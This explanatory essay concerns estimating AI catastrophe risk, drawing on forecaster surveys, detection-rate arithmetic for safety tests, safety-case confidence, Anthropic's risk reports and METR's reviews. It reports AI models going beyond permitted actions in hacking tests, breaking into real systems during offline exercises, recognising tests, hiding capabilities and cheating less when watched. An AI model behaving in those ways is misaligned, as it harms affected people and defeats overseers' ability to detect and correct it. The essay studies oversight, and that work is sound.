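Most published estimates come from people who reasoned from history instead of counting possibilities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

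In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the eight-week collaboration in 2023, nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 concerned participants were experts. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so their medians don't represent any wider population. The table compares these results with those of the institute's 2026 expert panel.

| Study | Group | What AI causes by 2100 | Median |
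|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Human extinction | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament | Domain experts | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 12% |
| 2023 collaboration | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 0.10%, later 0.12% |
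| 2023 collaboration | Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 25%, later 20% |
| 2026 panel | Experts, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| 2026 panel | Experts, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

In the 2023 study, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

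The two groups in that study gave similar odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They disagreed about what to expect by default once such AI existed. The sceptics assumed gradual change, and their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. The concerned group had past extinctions in mind and gave a median of 2045. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

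Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Nearly all of the disagreement would remain because it comes from their starting assumptions, and neither group expected to see much evidence about those by 2030.

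The sceptics did not regard their figures as reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Superforecasters also thought a smaller disaster was likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of May and June 2026, their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among experts.

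### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
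| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related, so they amount to fewer than four independent mistakes. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that predicted no change. The algorithm did well because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Assuming little change was therefore a good default for most subjects but a bad one for AI.

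These misses give forecasters who had been relying on slow progress a reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe, if they accept the 2026 panel's figures. The panel put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. But scores on a mathematics test don't show what powerful AI will do once it exists or how well society will respond, which is where the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 0.38% or 3% by picking out the most accurate forecasters.

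More recent estimates have the same limitation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute has set up a public dashboard where a group of language models forecasts such risks. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

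### Estimates without a reference class

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10%. Harford responded to such figures in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) by asking why anyone troubled by the complications shouldn't "just make up a number".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Most risk estimates use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be used to estimate its probability. A car insurer can use past drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict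 whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedent. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people's forecasts mostly reflect the views they held before taking up the subject. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to study the subject, which would raise estimates.

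A good track record doesn't solve this, in their view, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart reliably would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

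Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions, since only one event in 100 would have a true probability below 1%. If every question concerned a one-in-a-million event, 300 questions would be enough to cast doubt on someone who always answered 1%, because if those answers were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one of the events happening. But nobody can collect 300 separate chances for AI to wipe out humanity, so the objection holds in that case.

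Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They argue that serious limits on people's freedom need a justification the public can examine, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the limits. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that the risk might also be high, and that policies should help in that case too. The reader also questioned their claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. The second criticism is fair, because the claim requires comparing two risks that the essay considers impossible to estimate.

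### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) places the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

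His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but they had no large set of trials to prove it. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven people on board died. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

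Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times that. The comparison is loose, since it sets the risk of a single flight against a risk over most of a century, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. Price therefore criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have had the evidence needed to dismiss the danger, though he doesn't claim that it is real.

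One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, because a person can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price replies that experts' estimates of AI catastrophe are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates. A better reply would be that without a reference class, nobody can show that the risk is below one in 10 million, so the lack of a reference class can't justify dismissing the risk.

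A government could follow both Price's rule about which dangers deserve attention and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions by paying for safety research without limiting AI development. The two arguments conflict over measures that are expensive and would help only if the danger is real, such as a long pause in training more powerful systems. Neither side can settle that conflict by citing a forecaster's 0.38% or 20% when the number comes mostly from a default that the other side rejects.

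## Safety cases and company risk reports

AI companies have an advantage over forecasters because they can test the models they build. If the tests find nothing dangerous, a company lowers its estimate of the risk, but how far it should lower it depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the same tests. A company's announcement that a risk is low is therefore weak evidence if its method would often lead to the same conclusion when the risk was high.

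### What a clean test is worth

Suppose there is a prior probability p that a new model has a dangerous property, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage research. The company runs a test with detection rate d, the chance that the test reveals the property when it is present. For simplicity, assume that safe models always pass.

A clean result can come about in two ways. The model may be dangerous and slip through, which has a probability of p(1 − d), or it may be safe, which has a probability of 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd, so

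P(dangerous given a clean test) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table uses a prior of 10%.

| Detection rate | Share of dangerous models that pass | Risk left after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

A company that assumes a detection rate nobody has measured can greatly understate its risk. If it assumes 90% when the true rate is 20%, it will report a risk of 1.1%, although its evidence supports 8.2%. Four out of five dangerous models would pass, and the company would be 98.9% confident that each one was safe. This is false confidence, since the method often assigns high belief to a false claim.

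This mistake differs from dilution. Once S is large, a satellite analyst who enters every figure honestly gets a lower collision probability as tracking gets worse. By contrast, a company that honestly describes a worse test gets a higher probability of danger, approaching the prior as the test becomes useless. Unless the prior was already low, a poor test yields a low probability only when somebody overrates it. The remedies also differ, because the satellite operator needs better data, while the company may already have a good test and not know how good it is.

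False alarms make a clean result less informative. If the test flagged 20% of safe models as well as 20% of dangerous ones, passing it would leave the risk at 10%.

Running several tests helps if they miss different models. If three tests each catch half of all dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they would catch 87.5%, and a clean result on all three would leave a risk of 1.4%. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in all three, and then the second and third tests would add nothing. Training can also make a test less reliable. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on investigations by the testing organisation METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training taught its models to game the published benchmarks. If it did, the tests would catch fewer dangerous models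 even as scores improved.

Researchers can measure a detection rate by training some models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches. That rate applies to models that misbehave in the ways the researchers thought of. Anyone who has only a rough idea of d or p can use a range instead of a single number.

### Detection rates in practice

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had a 21% chance of this, a tester would have a 79% chance of missing the behaviour with one run and about a 10% chance with ten.

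These figures hold only for the institute's set-up, in which the model had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general releases. A thousand runs without internet access might not have revealed any such failure. A long series of clean tests can put an upper limit on how often a failure occurs, but only in conditions similar to those tested.

Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its models broke into real systems during exercises that were meant to be offline. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. The company came across the set in August 2026, while gathering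 material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is encouraging, although four is a small sample and the company already knew about them when it designed the wider search. The result would be more convincing if the search had also found a few dozen fake incidents that someone else had hidden in the transcripts.

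### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case may contain a mistake that no one has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the condition that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

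Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the case contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 5% if it does. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company did more work and cut its figure to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 0.2%.

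A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model of the particular problem or the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear device predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

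One of the paper's main examples is a study of whether a particle collider in the United States could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the study's upper bound on the risk.

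The collider argument had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would have been alive to observe it. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in a safety case does not show that the system is dangerous.

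When a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, doubt about its argument raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. This is the opposite of what dilution does. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could just as well lower a middling estimate. If a case put the risk at 10%, the same 1% chance of a flaw would hardly change it.

The weak point of the calculation is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed. The example used 5%. A value of 0.1% would bring the total to about 1 in 90,000, and 50% would bring it to 1 in 200. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest term to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

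Adding a second argument helps more than refining the first, provided the two don't share a flaw. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in 10,000 times, and the total risk in the example falls to about six in a million. Physicists similarly used several arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any that neither evaporated nor stayed charged would grow too slowly to matter, or else others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

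### Measuring confidence in a safety case

Steve Barrett and colleagues try to quantify this kind of doubt in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case usually ends in a plain conclusion, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and the people who approve the system need to know how much to trust that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby developed. The company first builds a positive argument from evidence to conclusion. Then it and outside critics look for doubts, known as defeaters, and the company decides whether the doubts that remain are small enough.

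In a hypothetical example, a company claims that it would take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. The claim depends on monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and having an emergency shutdown procedure, and on these steps following one another without delay. The method requires the company to write down that last assumption, so critics can challenge it. A critic might also produce evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure.

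This is a sensible discipline even if no one attaches a number to the result, but justifying a number is harder. For a seven-part fragment of the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues find that 95% confidence overall would require 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If each part were 95% certain, overall confidence would be only 70%. They think 99.3% would be very difficult to justify, particularly for judgments about the future, and a complete case has many more than seven parts.

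Multiplying assumes that the parts are independent. The other method adds up the doubts about each part, 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, so overall confidence is at least 95.1% however the parts are related. Both methods apply to a chain in which every part must hold. If a company instead has two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% certain, the chance that both fail is 1%.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the individual parts with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and then revise. They replace the experts with language models so that other people can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. Getting 99.3% again would show that the procedure is stable, but not that 99.3% is right, because the models may all have absorbed the same published figures, as Kauk's 241 probably did.

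Barrett and colleagues explain confidence using a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day with 95% confidence. He gets that figure from his record, since he has been wrong on one in 20 of the days he said would be sunny. No company has a comparable record of how often safety cases for advanced AI have turned out to be right.

They also note that confidence in a claim may be high only because it was high before anyone collected evidence, so they recommend looking at how much the evidence changed it. In the earlier example, a company that starts out 90% sure of safety and runs a test with a 20% detection rate ends up about 92% sure, so the test added less than two percentage points. One of the measures they use is named after Keynes, although it tracks changes in probability, not what he meant by weight.

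Confidence in an argument is also easy to confuse with the probability that a system is safe. Barrett and colleagues got a confidence of 0.2 for one claim in the cyber case, which meant that the argument gave the claim little support, not that there was an 80% chance of danger. Likewise, 95% confidence in a safety case leaves a 5% chance that the case fails, and the risk depends on how dangerous the system would be if the case failed.

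Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which only one of 19 safety practitioners viewed numerical confidence methods positively and 13 viewed them negatively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the absolute numbers mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments or to find an argument's weakest part, which seems the best use for them.

The authors prefer visual displays to text wherever possible when communicating confidence to executives, who may have little technical background. A diagram of the argument could quickly show an executive where the doubts lie. But if it gave only a percentage for each claim, a figure from 1,000 trials would look the same as one that language models had guessed. A company could avoid this by marking which numbers came from measurements.

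### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its own models might act against its wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice exercise. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words as the pilot report. It became less reassuring in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and again in August.

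| Date | Models | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

The structure of the argument also changed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) started from p in the formula. Its first claim concerned prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models, and its second concerned test results. The August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from d, with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing.

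Several of the August claims use "misalignment" to mean, roughly, anything in a model's processing that could influence its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, which include undermining safety research and escaping the company's control. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs so narrowly that they could miss it. The table lists the most relevant claims.

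| Claim | Evidence | Relevant limitation that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they do badly at hidden reasoning and at disguising what they do | The capabilities may be stronger than the company believes |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments in training misaligned models, analysis of the training process, and an alignment assessment | Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly with scale |
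| Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker evidence of the same kinds | This misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected |

Most of these limitations concern the detection rate. If models recognise tests, or hide things better than the company thinks, more of the dangerous ones would pass. A sudden change with scale would instead undermine the prior, because earlier models would be a poor guide to new ones.

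The four kinds of evidence for the second claim all depend to some extent on the first claim, so they are not fully independent safeguards. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, and each kind of evidence would expose half of all dangerous models. If the misses were independent, one dangerous model in 16 would evade all four, and a model with a clean record would have a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose one dangerous model in five has covert capabilities strong enough to evade all four, while the odds for the rest are unchanged. A quarter of dangerous models would then go undetected, and the same clean record would leave a 2.7% chance of danger. These numbers are not Anthropic's, but the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did.

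The evidence for the first claim comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might fail on purpose. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he thinks the claim is probably true for now. He also notes that the narrow context in which a model misbehaves could be any situation where it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic trained one experimental model to seek high scores by any means, and the model cheated significantly less when researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, so a test presented that way would have understated its tendency to cheat.

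thezvi found two of the other claims weaker. Anthropic thinks it is somewhat likely that it would prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. He replies that if such misalignment existed and nobody had detected it, then probably nobody would have dealt with it either. The company also claims that its eight routes to catastrophe are sufficient for assessing the risk. He objects that explaining how one has dealt with eight dangers says little about a ninth, because the eight are the ones the company prepared for. He came away slightly less confident that the risk was low, since he had expected stronger arguments.

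According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Uncertainty therefore raised the rating, whereas it would have lowered the number in the satellite calculation. This is to Anthropic's credit. But because the change mostly reflects lower confidence in the evidence, it isn't a good measure of how much the danger grew.

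Anthropic retrospectively changed another rating, the "very low" it had given one category of risk from chemical and biological weapons in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company made the change after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards that it had not noticed at the time. The February argument contained a flaw of the sort that Ord and colleagues warn about, and nobody could have found it by reading the argument.

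Outsiders cannot easily tell how often Anthropic's ratings have been wrong, because "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions they could check. Cotra complains more broadly that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She writes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Readers who can see how a test works and what it found can judge for themselves how much it would miss.

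### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Three reviews from 2026 show how an outside reviewer can agree with a rating while criticizing the argument for it.

In May, METR reviewed the company's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. The company had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

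METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The company's argument was inadequate but its conclusion was probably right, which a reader of the original document could not have known.

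Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claims about misalignment in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

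That last doubt concerns the detection rate. If the methods might have given the same result for a riskier model, their result is weak evidence, and something else has to support the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on limited capability. This is a legitimate reason to call a risk low, but it can quickly stop applying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that nobody would. The risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises 50-fold to 2.5%, even though the evidence about alignment and the other two probabilities are unchanged.

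Capability itself is getting harder to measure. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Axios quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. Anthropic also has a harder test, in which models diagnose past technical problems from inside the company. According to thezvi, Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, and Anthropic would expect a model able to replace its researchers to solve 85%.

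METR's third review of the year, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July had been low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress because AI is doing the research, and Anthropic believed its models had not reached it. Both of METR's findings can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, but the warning is less useful if people recognise it only months later.

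How much a reviewer's agreement is worth depends partly on the conditions of the review. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August document, and Anthropic could veto publication. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. For the November review, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

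A company's veto over publishing a review can weaken the review as evidence even if the company never uses it. Suppose a reviewer would notice 80% of serious problems and the company would suppress half of the reviews that reported them. The public would then hear about only 40% of serious problems, although it could also learn something from the silence if the company had announced the review in advance. Giving up the veto therefore makes a favourable review more informative.

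METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The companies are easier to compare this way than if each had written its own report and chosen its own claims, tests and words for risk.

Companies can also respond differently to inconclusive evidence. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A company that waits until it can rule out a danger has reason to delay after an uninformative test, while one that delays only when it sees signs of danger might proceed.

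## Belief functions

A company whose tests are uninformative has little evidence that its model is dangerous and little evidence that it is safe. A single probability cannot express both facts, because the probabilities of danger and safety must add up to one, so a low value for one means a high value for the other. Dempster–Shafer theory drops this requirement for degrees of belief, so both can be low. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

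An analyst using the theory has one unit of "mass" to divide among sets of possible answers. Mass on a set represents evidence that the true answer is somewhere in the set, without indicating where. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, gives the standard definitions, where m(B) is the mass on a set B:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies wholly inside A

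Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A).

If all the mass is on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and the result is an ordinary probability.

Lohn's six-sided die, with three faces still unseen, shows how this works.

| What the faces are | Set | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| One seen star | {star} | 1/6 |
| Two seen blanks | {blank} | 2/6 |
| Three unseen faces | {star, blank} | 3/6 |

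The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have one. The plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, because all three unseen faces could also have stars. Lohn puts the probability of a star at 1/3, since one of the three seen faces has a star. That would be the true chance if exactly one of the unseen faces had a star.

For the die, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest values that the true chance could have, but they do not always have that meaning. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, imagines that a witness called Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he puts 0.9 of the mass on "a tree fell". The other 0.1 goes on the set {fell, did not fall}, because an unreliable witness may still be right. His belief that no tree fell is zero. A Bayesian would also need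 a prior probability that a tree had fallen, and Shafer thinks there may be no evidence on which to base one.

### Equal belief behind unequal probabilities

For AI risk, Lohn uses a triplet [C, N, I], in which C is the support for catastrophe, N is the support for no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, he uses

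p = C/(C + N).

He applies this to two estimates, 0.1% and 25%, which are close to the starting medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

Two people could therefore agree exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, because they disagree about how strong the case against it is.

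Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked either group for a triplet. Based on the reasons each group gave, he expects the concerned group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N, which would be a more ordinary disagreement.

The 25% in the second row is also very sensitive to small changes, because it comes from the ratio of two tiny numbers that together make up 0.2% of the mass. If N were 0.0005 instead of 0.0015, p would be 50%. It is hard to believe that anyone could tell those two amounts of support apart by thinking about them.

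### Turning a triplet into a probability

The formula has a worse problem when one kind of evidence is missing. Lohn suggests that an expert who says "25%" might mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which is modest support for catastrophe, none against it and a lot of ignorance. The formula turns this into 0.25/(0.25 + 0) = 1, which means catastrophe is certain.

The formula can produce certainty of safety just as easily. An analyst with only slight evidence of safety might write [0, 0.01, 0.99], and the formula would put the risk at zero. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

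The formula omits I, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence already collected. That might be reasonable for someone who had seen 90 faces of a 100-sided die, but not when nearly all the evidence is missing. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance acts as a 50% prior. A Bayesian who started from 50% and treated the triplet as evidence would actually get (C + I)/(1 + I), which is 57% for [0.25, 0, 0.75].

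Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, split the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the probability is C + I/2. For the die this is 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12, the chance of a star if each hidden face is equally likely to be a star or a blank. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes his approach as having two levels, one where people hold beliefs and one where they convert them into probabilities to act. The 2018 review also describes a rival rule that makes probabilities proportional to plausibility. With two outcomes, this rule gives the same answer as the Bayesian calculation from a 50% prior.

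| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Equal split | Proportional to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% | 57% |
| [0, 0.01, 0.99] | 0% | 49.5% | 49.7% |

The equal split avoids false certainty, but it turns a sceptic's 0.1% into 25%. Most of that 25% is half of the sceptic's ignorance.

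Smets argued in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) that any other conversion would lead to irrational betting. His rule still depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If "catastrophe" in [0.25, 0, 0.75] is split into extinction and permanent disempowerment, catastrophe receives two-thirds of the 0.75 left open by the evidence, and its probability rises from 62.5% to 75%. If the list instead has one kind of catastrophe and nine kinds of good future, the probability falls to 32.5%. The rule applies the principle of indifference only to the mass that the evidence leaves open. Smets answered that people must choose their list of outcomes before converting, but this does not help them decide which list to use.

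*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) adds that the rule has no parameter for how much a decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. Shafer rejects the conversion altogether because he thinks people should not pretend to have evidence they lack in order to make a decision look tidier.

### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the opinions of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence of safety.

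Either way, the analyst multiplies each part of A's mass by each part of B's and gets the same products, but they mean different things in the two cases.

| A | B | Product | If the rest is ignorance | If the rest is evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.03 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | The rest, 0.8 | 0.12 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
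| The rest, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.17 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| The rest, 0.85 | The rest, 0.8 | 0.68 | Ignorance | No catastrophe |

If the rest is ignorance, the first three products all support catastrophe, so belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. Nothing counts against catastrophe, so plausibility is 1.

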